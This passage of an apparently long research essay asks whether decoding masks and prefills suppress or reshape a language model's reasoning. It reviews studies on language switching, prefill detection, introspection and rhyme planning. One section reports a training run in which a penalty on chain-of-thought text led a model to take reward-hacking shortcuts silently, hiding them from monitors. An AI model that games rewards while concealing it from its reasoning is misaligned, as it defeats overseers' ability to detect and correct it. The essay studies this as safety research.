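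QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of the model from the NoWait study, switched languages in 77 percent of its replies to 500 mathematics problems in Chinese (the MATH500 benchmark), with an average of about seven switches per problem. It hardly ever switched when given the same problems in English. When a mask kept it to Chinese on the Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0017).

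Their examples suggest some reasons for the switches. The model wrote the English word "undefined" for division by zero. One Chinese alternative can also mean "meaningless", and the other can suggest that nobody has defined the term yet. Both take two tokens, while "undefined" takes one. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it changed language entirely when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

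The same mask improved accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of fill-in-the-blank problems in the style of the Chinese college entrance examination. The model was better at these in Chinese, probably because it had seen them mostly in Chinese during training, but without the mask it still drifted into English.

The team then compared continuations of the same text, which the paraphrase test needs. They always chose the most likely token, so the model would produce the same reply every time. They then either blocked a switch that the model was about to make at one point in the reply or forced one that it was not. Everything before that point was identical, so any difference in the final answer had to come from that change. They called a switch beneficial if only the version with the switch ended in the right answer, and harmful if only the version without it did.

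They trained a small network to predict these effects from the model's internal activations and used it to block or force switches during generation. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points across random splits of the problems. Even on Gaokao Cloze, where an all-Chinese mask had helped, two thirds of the interventions favoured English.

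This complicates the paraphrase test, which assumes an expression can change while the thinking stays the same. In a chain of thought, the words are also the input to the next step. A Chinese word with two meanings gives the network slightly different input than "undefined" does, which sometimes changes the answer. A mask that removes only an expression at one step can therefore still change the thinking at later steps.

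Li, Xin and colleagues warn that the loss on MATH500 may come partly from the hard constraint itself. If the model has begun a sentence that leads naturally to an English term, the mask leaves only candidates that had low probability. They tested only mathematics and one pair of languages.

### Masks that improve reasoning

If the words of a chain of thought affect later steps, a mask could also improve the reasoning by forcing better words. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found cases of this. They masked by script, for example allowing only the Latin alphabet or only Chinese characters, because scripts are easier to tell apart than languages. They masked the reasoning but not the answer.

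The team tested three distilled models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They translated the puzzles from English into five other languages. For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, forcing the models to reason in Latin letters or Chinese characters raised accuracy. When restricted to Latin letters, the models solved 44 to 115 percent more Hindi puzzles than they did without a mask. In all three languages, the models did worst when they reasoned in the script of the question.

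For puzzles in English, French and Chinese, restricting a model to the native script gave about the same accuracy as no mask, and restricting it to a foreign script lowered accuracy. So the mask helped when it moved a model towards a script that was common in its training data, and hurt when it moved the model away from one that suited the question.

The team also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. When the 70-billion-parameter model processed Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the intermediate layers, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the last ones. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in these layers and in the written reasoning. For Arabic and Hindi puzzles, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1.

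With Hindi puzzles, then, a mask that forbids Latin letters blocks the script that the intermediate layers favour, which might explain why forcing the native script did so badly. But the correlations rest on only seven difficulty levels and don't show that the internal script causes the written one. The method also identifies only the script of the highest-scoring token, not a line of reasoning.

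All the models in these masking experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and none has more than 72 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues partly repeated the NoWait experiment in 2026, but with small models from 2025. The 7B model seems to have been better at finding other words than the 1.5B one, and the strongest current models may be better still. They may also need the masked words less, because they can do more within a single run of the network.

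### Penalising words during training

Developers can also discourage words through training. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 reasoning model for keeping to one language. Li, Xin and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that this reward lowered accuracy. Their own mask had a similar effect, but a reward changes the network's weights and a mask does not.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more revealing case, a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The figures appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes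 in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. Someone who read only the reasoning might have mistakenly concluded that the model had largely stopped taking shortcuts.

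These figures show that the model still took shortcuts but mentioned them less often. Suppose that it took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number rose by 26 percent, as the signs of shortcuts in its solutions did. The number it didn't mention would then have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to about 80. That is a drop of only a tenth, far smaller than the drop in the vocabulary. Much of the drop in vocabulary may therefore come from briefer mentions, different wording, or fewer passages in which the model considered a shortcut and rejected it.

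A simplified scoring rule shows how this can happen. A solution earns one point if it passes the tests and loses one if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. An open shortcut scores zero, while a silent shortcut and an honest solution both score one. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so it favours silent shortcuts as much as honest solutions. On problems the model can rarely solve honestly, most of the high-scoring attempts will be silent shortcuts.

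Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. In that run, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

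Unlike training, a mask leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer who removes it gets the old text back. The network also still gives the forbidden word a probability, so anyone with access to the logits can see how much the mask removed. After training, the word may have hardly any probability, and no one can tell from the text or the logits that anything is missing.

A mask on words also applies whether or not the answer is right. A model can avoid it by paraphrasing, and nothing rewards the model for leaving a step out. A penalty on meaning applies to paraphrases too, so a model avoids it by writing nothing about the matter. If developers trained a model with a mask on, its weights could adapt to the mask as well, but the masks on "wait" and on English acted only after training.

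The paraphrase test would have given the wrong result for many of the silent shortcuts. The step no longer appears in the reasoning, which would suggest that the model had stopped thinking of it, but the solution shows that the model took the shortcut anyway. Google could detect this because a shortcut leaves traces in the solution, but a silent recheck that confirms the answer usually leaves none.

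When a model takes a shortcut without mentioning it in the chain of thought, it may or may not be suppressing a thought. The network might still represent internally that it is about to cheat, but no longer write this down. Or training might have turned the shortcut into a habit that the network carries out without representing it as cheating, much as a person can take a familiar turn without thinking about the route.

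## What the network retains of a continuation it could not write

A model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it may still represent the shortcut internally, and it could likewise represent a token that masking prevents it from writing. When software forbids "Let me check", the network has already done the computation that made the phrase the likely opening, and later steps can still use part of that computation.

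### What stays in the cache

At the first masked step in the example about 91, the network has just processed the last token of the user's question. For that token, each layer has computed two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the software stores in the key-value cache. In later steps, each layer uses them through attention. It computes a third list, the query, from the newest token, compares it with the stored keys, and averages the stored values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query best.

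A layer computes its key and value from the output of the layer before it. The cache therefore reflects the output of every layer except the last, whose output goes only into the logits. If the middle layers had computed a factor of 91, or a plan to check the number before answering, later steps could read this from the cache. They can't read the probability of 0.70, because it never goes back into the network.

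The mask leaves no entry, so masked and unmasked runs diverge only when the network processes the next token. Unless the prompt mentions the format, the brace is the only sign that a mask was applied.

A mask that leaves only one candidate has the same effect on the network as a prefill, which is text that someone else puts in the model's reply for the model to continue. If the developer had typed the brace and the key "prime" into the reply, the network would have received the same tokens and computed the same cache entries. So experiments with prefills are also evidence about masks, although researchers usually insert a word or sentence with some content, whereas a mask often forces only punctuation.

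### How a network reacts to an unexpected token

The usual measure of how unexpected a token is, its surprisal, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. After a masked step, this splits into two parts:

```
-log p(v) = -log Z - log q(v)
```

The first part is the push of the mask, and the second is the token's surprisal under the masked probabilities. The brace in the example scores 3.00 nats, all from the mask. The answer "true" scores 0.62 nats, of which only 0.11 comes from the mask. The network could at best recover only the total. A surprising brace doesn't prove that there was a mask, because a brace with a probability of 0.05 would also open one unmasked reply in twenty.

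Some networks internally represent how surprising a token was. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) grouped the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B by how improbable the incoming token had been, then averaged each group. The averages formed a curve ordered from expected tokens to unexpected ones. The researchers then steered the network by shifting its activations in a chosen direction while it ran. Steering towards the high-surprise averages raised the entropy of the next prediction, a measure of how widely the network spreads its probability over possible tokens, and steering towards the low-surprise averages lowered it.

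This is better evidence than the curve alone, because a network can represent something without using it. The same model also represented its own entropy, but steering along that representation across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats.

In another experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey forced lower-ranked tokens into the text, which is close to what a mask does. They kept the preceding text fixed, added one token from a chosen rank in the network's prediction, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line:

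```
(H' - H) / H  ≈  a × (S - H) / H + b
```

H is the entropy before the added token, H' is the entropy after it, and S is the token's surprisal. The slope a was about the same for a chat model in conversation, the same model reading web pages, and a base model (one that has been through only the first stage of training) reading ordinary text. The constant b was strongly negative in conversation and near zero in the other two cases. This means that in conversation the chat model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as it should have expected.

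In the example about 91, the entropy before the first token is 0.91 nats. "Let me check" has a surprisal of 0.36 nats and the brace 3.00, so the rule predicts that the network will be less certain after the brace than after the phrase. But the rule holds on average over many texts, and a brace from a familiar schema may be followed by very predictable text.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tests a harsher version of this by replacing every "the" a model writes with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and letting the model continue. A mask that allowed only "scarf" at those steps would have produced the same text. In all 19 open-weight models, the tokens after a replacement were more surprising than those in a normal answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats on average.

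The models' replies rarely explained the problem. According to a panel of three of the tested models, between 62 and 97 percent of the replies became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word. Depending on the model, 1 to 46 percent remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1 percent overall said it had replaced another. When the models offered an explanation, they usually attributed the word to a typo, a joke of their own, or a mistake in the user's question.

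The higher surprisal doesn't show that these networks retained their earlier preference for "the", because text with "scarf" in the wrong places is hard for any reader to predict. A grammar mask usually disrupts the text less, since the most probable permitted token becomes the top choice. But if models so rarely identify a replacement this crude, a model's failure to mention a mask is almost no evidence of what the network has retained.

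### Topics chosen before the first word

A network can also settle in advance what its reply will be about. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher or an invention, and then discuss it. They sampled 50 replies to each request. In all eight domains, the chat model chose the same topic more often than the base model did, and its replies covered fewer topics.

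They then paired each open request with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis", and inserted the same words, "Haggis is", at the start of both replies. The chat model was less certain about the rest of its reply after the open request, where it probably would not have chosen haggis. This held in all eight domains. The effect was reversed in the base model, perhaps because naming any food narrowed the range of possible replies.

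To test whether the model could use a stored topic, they edited its cache. They told the model there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer the request, analyse its answer, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". At some point before the verdict, they replaced the cache entries for the user's request with those from the paired request, leaving the text of the reply unchanged.

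The researchers made the swap in both directions. In one direction, the model had freely chosen a food and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers swapped in the entries for "Describe haggis", the model wrongly reported that its reply had a prefilled opening. They could produce this false alarm in all eight domains by choosing a suitable starting point for the swap, and in five when they started from the first generated token.

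In the reverse test, the reply did start with inserted words about haggis, and the model had correctly detected them. The researchers ran this test in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical element, art form and technology. Swapping in the entries for the matching specific request lowered the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 for the chemical element.

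The swap worked even when the researchers made it just before the model began to analyse its answer. The model must therefore have compared the reply with the cached request at that point, rather than relying on a verdict it had reached while writing. This comparison did not use the surprise signal either. When the researchers applied only the part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions, the verdict did not change, while the rest of the change had the full effect.

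Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped entries as a stored intention. A simpler reading is that the swap changed the question. The cache entries for "Describe haggis" contain the request for haggis as well as any plan to write about it. A reply about pizza doesn't fit that request, and the mismatch alone could lead the model to judge that the reply had been tampered with, without using any plan. The experiment shows that information in the cache can change how a model judges text it has already produced. To show that this information is a plan, researchers would have to change the plan and leave the question unchanged.

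### Making a model accept an inserted word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence, such as one about a crookedly hung painting, and asked which word came to mind. The software then forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". On the next turn, the user asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

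Lindsey then added the concept of bread to the network's activations while it processed the sentence, before the forced answer. To get the concept, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. After this change, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said that it had meant to say "bread", and it sometimes invented a reason. Lindsey kept the question and the sentence the same, so a changed question can't explain this result, though it can explain the result of the haggis swap.

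The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and several controls. Planting a concept that didn't match the forced word did not have the same effect, and neither did planting the matching concept after the forced word, while the user was asking about it. The effect was strongest in a layer slightly past the middle of the network, and larger in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 than in the older models.

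This is good evidence that these models use earlier activations to judge whether a word was theirs. It is less clear that those activations represent an intention. The planted concept might have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" became a sensible answer to the original question. Lindsey partly addressed this by checking that the model could still repeat the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with the wrong thing.

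In a separate test of how well models can report on their activations, Lindsey told them that a researcher might plant a thought and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test on open models and separated noticing a planted concept from naming it. They argue that models can detect something unusual without reliably identifying it, and often guess a common word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) acknowledges that models can detect such changes, but examines whether they represent their own state or merely react to an irregularity and report it.

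This suggests that asking the model is a poor test of what it retains from a masked continuation. A network might retain and use the factors of 91 without being able to report them. It might also report that it had been about to check the number because that is a plausible answer.

### How well models recognise inserted text

Models differ greatly in how well they recognise text they did not write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to state simple preferences, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice and asked the model whether it had written all the text in its replies.

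Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on whether they were in its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. It never disowned an unaltered reply. With the prompt that worked best, it detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how the researchers asked. Detection also depended on whether the inserted text matched its style.

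The results were just as uneven for longer transcripts. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising other models' work on programming tasks but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the programming transcripts as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written. Some of the apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues removed the tags, the results changed substantially.

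If models recognised inserted text by comparing it with their own stored predictions, they should detect it more easily in text they had mostly written themselves. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that the tested models were only modestly good at detecting changes, and did about as well with their own reasoning as with another model's. The models also struggled to say what had changed. They may have looked for text that seemed out of place, as a human editor would.

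### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence that a network can settle on a particular word early comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that the network already represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line (recounted in Jacopin, 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*). When they weakened these representations and added one for "green", the ending changed only if they did so at the line break.

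In a test on 25 poems, adding a different planned word made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. The researchers found representations of planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

If a mask had forbidden "rabbit" at the end of that line, it would have blocked a word that the network had selected several words earlier and that had already shaped the line. Of the evidence discussed here, this comes closest to a network forming content that software then keeps out of the output.

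Not every model stores its rhyme this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes trained on the activations at the next word. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, in 63 percent of its lines when the replacement was made at the most effective layer. The other models rarely switched, although their activations at the line break also contained the rhyme. These models did switch when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so they apparently took the rhyme directly from that word and didn't need a plan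 at the line break.

Other studies of open models are consistent with this. *What's the plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) found evidence of rhyme planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that steering at the end of the first line could change the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Jacopin tested models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. Replacing all the activations there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

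As Ma and Rui's results show, a probe that found 7 and 13 in the activations behind the masked reply would not prove that those activations affected the answer.

### A stored topic is not a stored calculation

A plan to write about haggis, or to end a line with "rabbit", is a single choice. But to work out that 91 is 7 times 13, a model normally tries several divisors, and each attempt depends on the last. A network could easily store the plan "check the number first" without having any results from the check.

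Ma and Rui also tried their probes on ordinary text. The probes were less accurate for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. This suggests that networks do not generally hold their next sentence in readable form before they write it, though a simple probe may miss information stored in a more complicated form.

A model's internal states also become more informative as it writes. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked a language model to imagine the scenes described in picture captions, then measured how well its internal states grouped the captions by the similarity of the actual pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, states from the generated description scored 0.410 and states from the prompt only 0.184, although the prompt contained the whole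 caption. The useful information was spread across the description's tokens, so a mask that blocks the description prevents most of the states that would have carried it.

Arithmetic shows the gap most clearly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compares replies with and without written reasoning in two small open models. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 85 percent of school-level word problems with reasoning and 9 percent without. On calculations with several steps, it scored 66 percent with reasoning and almost zero without. If the model had usually completed these calculations before writing anything and could use the results, its direct answers should have been much better. Stronger models can do more in one run of the network, so the gap will be smaller for them on problems like these.

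### Testing for "7 times 13"

No published study seems to have examined a network's activations at a step where a grammar mask blocked a probable token. The closest studies mask ordinary words and measure only what the model then writes. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. With the small model Gemma 3 4B, a second copy guessed the target word from the description. The target was among its ten best guesses 17.0 percent of the time when software blocked the forbidden words, compared with 11.3 percent when a prompt merely asked the model to avoid them. The model evidently could still use the ideas behind the blocked words, but the target was in its prompt, so it could always refer back to it.

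The effect of a mask also depends on where in a word it falls. In *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), Gemma 3 12B was still 81 percent accurate when the software blocked its preferred tokens only at the start of words. Its accuracy fell to 1 percent when the software blocked tokens in the middle of words, even though it blocked fewer of them. A network can usually express the same content differently if it is blocked before it starts a word, but once it has written part of the word, it has to continue the fragment with something that doesn't fit.

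To test this directly in the running example, researchers could look for "7 times 13" in the activations at the masked step, remove it, and see whether the answer changes. They would need an open model and a few hundred numbers, some prime and some the product of two primes, because a single number could give a misleading result. The numbers should be ones the model classifies correctly with written working but often gets wrong without it.

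The researchers would start with the activations at the last token of the question, from which the network computes its scores for "Let me check" and the brace. These activations are the same with and without a mask, so this part of the test needs no mask. They would train a probe on some of the numbers and test whether it can read the factors of the others from the activations. They should also run the probe on replies in which the model has just written the factors. If it fails there too, its failure at the masked step is not evidence that the network lacks the factors. A second probe should look for the bare verdict "not prime", since the network may have memorised the verdict without the factors.

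If the probe finds 7 and 13, the researchers would next remove that information by replacing that part of the activations with the average for numbers that have other factors. They would then apply the mask and let the model answer. They should record the odds of "true" to "false" as well as the answer, because a small shift in the odds could leave the answer unchanged. As controls, they would remove random information of the same size, and check that the model could still repeat the number and say whether it was odd.

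The digits of 91 remain in the cache, so the network could also find the factors after the mask had forced the brace. To detect this, the researchers would repeat the removal at every later token up to the answer. The main possible results are these:

| Factors readable at the masked step? | Effect of removing them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | "false" becomes less likely | the network had the factors before the mask acted and used them |
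| yes | none, even when removed at every later step | the factors were present but the answer did not depend on them |
| yes | "false" becomes less likely only when removed at later steps too | the network found the factors again, or first used them, after the mask acted |
| no | nothing to remove | the network had probably not found the factors when the mask acted |

The reverse experiment would add the factors to a masked run that lacks them. It could use the method of Mehrafarin and Konstas, who took internal states from a model's written reasoning and copied each one separately into a run where the model had to answer at once. On average, 17 percent of the states from LLaMA 3.1 8B led to the right answer. If copying in a state that contained "7 times 13" changed the answer from "true" to "false", the network could evidently use the factors when it had them, and the masked run was probably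 wrong because it lacked them.

The researchers would have to choose that state carefully. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied states from late layers, close to the output, where a state may mostly contain the next word. A state from just before the model writes "not prime" could transfer the verdict without the factors. A state from just after "13" in "7 times 13" would be better, if the second probe detected no verdict in it.

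A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, since a network could store the factors in a form that the probe can't read. A failure to find factors in a small model also would not show that a larger one had to write them down, because Jacopin's small models had no detectable rhyme plan at the line break, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B had one.

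## Suppressed, prevented or reshaped

Even if researchers ran this test and found the factors of 91 at the masked step, they would still have to decide whether the mask had suppressed a thought, which depends on what suppression requires. The definitions below apply to one content at a time, such as "91 is 7 times 13", and compare the masked reply with what the model would probably have written from the same input without a mask.

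- A mask suppresses a content if the content had formed inside the network, the model would have expressed it without the mask, and the mask blocked it after it had formed.
- A mask prevents a content if the content had not formed when the mask acted, would have formed without the mask, and never did because the mask blocked a step it depended on.
- A mask reshapes a content if the model still expresses it, but in other words or with a somewhat different meaning.

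A thought has formed when an internal state carries its content and can guide what the model writes. Suppose a probe finds the factors 7 and 13 in the model's internal state at the masked step, but when researchers remove them from that state in an unmasked run, the model still tries a few divisors and writes "7 times 13". The model would then seem to get the factors from its written steps, so blocking those steps would count as preventing the thought, even though the network already held some trace of the result.

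The sampler draws at random, so whether the model "would have expressed it" is a matter of probability. In the running example, the unmasked model writes "Let me check" and goes on to state the factors 63 percent of the time, which seems often enough for "suppressed" to apply. If a remark had a probability of 2 percent, "suppressed" would be an exaggeration, because the model was unlikely to write it even without the mask.

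Timing also matters, because a grammar mask acts at every step. The factors might be absent when the mask forces the opening brace but form two tokens later, while the network processes the key "prime". The mask would then suppress them from that point on, since the schema doesn't allow them, but it would not have prevented them. If a model writes the factors in an unmasked chain of thought, a mask on the answer suppresses them only in the answer.

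A content can be suppressed without affecting the later text. If someone interrupts a speaker, who then forgets the point, the interruption still stopped the speaker from making it. The same could happen in a network. The output of the last layer goes into the logits and never into the cache, so a content that first took shape there could form, be blocked by the mask and leave no trace. So although lasting influence is good evidence that a content formed, the lack of it is only weak evidence that it did not.

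### Slips that speakers catch

Psychologists have asked a similar question about people, whether a speaker who says the right words had first formed the wrong ones. Motley, Camden and Baars studied this in 1982 by inducing spoonerisms, slips that swap the first sounds of two words. Nooteboom and Quené (2008) explain the technique in *Self-monitoring and feedback*. Participants silently read word pairs on a screen, about one per second. Several pairs have the same initial sounds in the same order, such as "dove ball", "deer back" and "dark bone". The next pair, "barn door", reverses those sounds, and a signal tells the participant to say it aloud. Participants occasionally say "darn bore" instead.

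Motley, Camden and Baars compared word pairs that become vulgar when their first sounds are swapped, such as "tool kits", with pairs that become something harmless. Participants made fewer vulgar slips than harmless ones. The researchers also measured the galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies arousal. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) reports that the response was higher for pairs that could produce a taboo slip, even when the participant made no slip.

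Nooteboom and Quené conclude that the taboo words were "actually present in inner speech before being edited out". If so, they were suppressed, but the skin response alone does not quite establish this. In the published experiments that Nooteboom and Quené surveyed, participants swapped the sounds in only 0.8 to 8.2 percent of test pairs, so many correct responses may have involved no slip at all, even an internal one. A participant might also have become tense after noticing that "tool kits" was a risky pair. Noticing this would require representing the vulgar phrase in some way, but the participant need not have been about to say it. The skin response is therefore better evidence that the words had formed than that the participant would otherwise have said them.

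Later experiments have given mixed results. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, gave 32 German-speaking students 152 test pairs of each kind. On average, a student made 1.38 neutral slips and 0.65 taboo slips. Brain recordings showed a signal associated with conflict between two speech plans. It was stronger for the taboo pairs 600 to 800 milliseconds after a pair appeared, before the instruction to speak, but the difference was significant at only one of the six electrodes analysed. *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* (2024) again found fewer taboo slips than neutral ones, and slower responses to the taboo pairs, but a taboo effect in the brain recordings appeared only in the participants with Tourette's. Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues (2023), in *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we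 stumble upon our words*, found no significant difference between the numbers of taboo and neutral slips, but their 55 participants made only 37 slips in total, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

Interrupted slips are clearer evidence that speakers suppress words. A speaker who should say "bad game" may begin "g...", stop, and then say "bad game". Gauvin and Hartsuiker explain that hearing an error, recognising it and stopping should take about 350 to 400 milliseconds. Yet many interruptions come around 140 milliseconds after the error begins, so the speaker must have detected the mistake in planned speech, before hearing it. The wrong word had already formed, and the speaker's own monitoring stopped it partway through.

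The same research includes a dispute similar to the one about masks. Slips produce real words more often than nonsense, so "barn door" becomes "darn bore" more readily than "bad game" becomes "gad bame". One explanation is that speakers form both kinds of slip but catch more of the nonsense before saying it. The other is that sounds and familiar words reinforce each other during planning, so fewer nonsense slips form. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting completed slips, just as we can't tell from a model's accuracy whether a mask suppressed its reasoning or prevented it.

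Nooteboom and Quené therefore also counted the slips that speakers cut short. In eight earlier experiments, real words outnumbered nonsense words by 234 to 132 among completed slips, but the two were almost even among interrupted slips, at 172 to 177. That could happen if planning favours real words while monitoring catches more of the nonsense. Their own two experiments supported this combination. Similarly, when a mask removes a kind of remark from a model's replies, it may suppress the remark in some replies and prevent it in others.

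### Competing candidates

In these experiments, the words on the screen determine what the speaker is supposed to say, but ordinary speech has no such script. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Dennett contrasts two deliberately exaggerated accounts of how a person comes to insult someone. In the first, a central planner decides on a message and orders other parts of the mind to put it into words. In the second, which Dennett calls pandemonium, many simple processes propose words and phrases in parallel, and others favour whatever suits the speaker's state of mind. In this account, a threat to knock the other person's teeth out forms but is never spoken, "You big meany!" is too feeble, and the speaker says "Your feet are too big!" by default. The speaker usually learns what the sentence is at the same time as the audience.

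If the first account is right, a thought is always complete before the words, so stopping the words leaves the thought unexpressed. If the second is right, there may be no definite thought until the words arrive, and the words that come most easily can change what the speaker means. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe". When the players asked which call he meant, he couldn't say.

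A language model also chooses among competing candidates, but at each step the candidates are single tokens. The first token of "Let me check" competes with an opening brace, not with a finished statement about the factors of 91. The rhyme experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to what Dennett describes, because the network represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the line.

Losing such a competition is not the same as being suppressed. The threat about teeth lost to other candidates, and nothing outside the competition removed it. Even without a mask, a model's sampler passes over thousands of tokens at every step. If each were a suppressed thought, a model would suppress thoughts whenever it wrote anything. The case is different when a mask removes the candidate that would probably have won.

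Dennett's second account can also explain reshaping. If the available words help to determine what a speaker means, a mask that changes those words can change the meaning as well as the wording. Dennett presents this account as a hunch that needs testing. The psycholinguist Pim Levelt had reviewed experiments on whether the ease of finding words affects how speakers plan a message, and the experiments had found no effect. Dennett replies that the tasks, such as describing a picture as fast as possible, left little room for creative speech. The effect is easier to establish in language models, because each token they write becomes input to the next step.

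### Edited before or after consciousness

*Time and the Observer* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) argues that there may be no fact about whether the brain edited some content before or after the person became conscious of it. In one example, a red spot flashes on a screen, and a fifth of a second later a green spot flashes nearby. People report seeing a single spot that moves across and changes colour about halfway. The brain could not have added the change to green until it had registered the green spot.

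They offer two explanations. The brain might hold back the red spot, as broadcasters delay a live programme to bleep out obscenities, and add the movement before the person is conscious of anything. They call this "Stalinesque", after Stalin's show trials. Or the person might briefly be conscious of two stationary spots before the brain replaces the memory with a false one. They call this "Orwellian", after the ministry in *1984* that rewrites history.

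Suppose people have to press a button as soon as they see red. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to respond equally fast whether or not a green spot follows, which seems to rule out a delay in consciousness. A defender of the Orwellian explanation will say that people were conscious of the red spot straight away, but a defender of the Stalinesque one can say that they pressed the button before they were conscious of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between the explanations is "a difference that makes no difference", because both fit everything people say and do, and the people themselves can't tell which is right.

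A critic could reply that a well-supported theory of consciousness might one day favour one explanation, even if no report can. But if Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, it might seem that there is also no fact about whether a thought had formed when a mask blocked its expression.

It does not follow, because their argument is about when a content becomes conscious, not when it forms. They hold that the brain events that fix contents have definite times and places. For instance, if someone sees a picture and says "dog", the brain's language areas must have had the content "dog" about a tenth of a second before the person said it. Researchers can work this out without knowing when the person became conscious of the dog. The definitions of suppression and prevention depend only on when a content formed.

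The order of events is also clearer in a language model than in a brain. At each step, the network finishes its computation before the software applies the mask. Dennett and Kinsbourne attribute the uncertainty about timing to slow neurons and say it would be negligible if brains were as fast as computers. So their argument would matter only if "thought" meant conscious thought, and then we would first have to know whether language models are conscious.

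### Where the comparison with people fails

People check their speech for appropriateness, meaning, grammar, sounds and intonation, according to Gauvin and Hartsuiker. Their standards also vary with the situation. For example, the usual preference for slips that form real words disappears when an experiment uses only nonsense words. Software that enforces a JSON grammar compares only characters, so it would block a polite sentence before the opening brace and allow any insult inside a free-text field. When a field has only a few permitted values, blocking a word can also block a meaning, even though the software doesn't check meaning.

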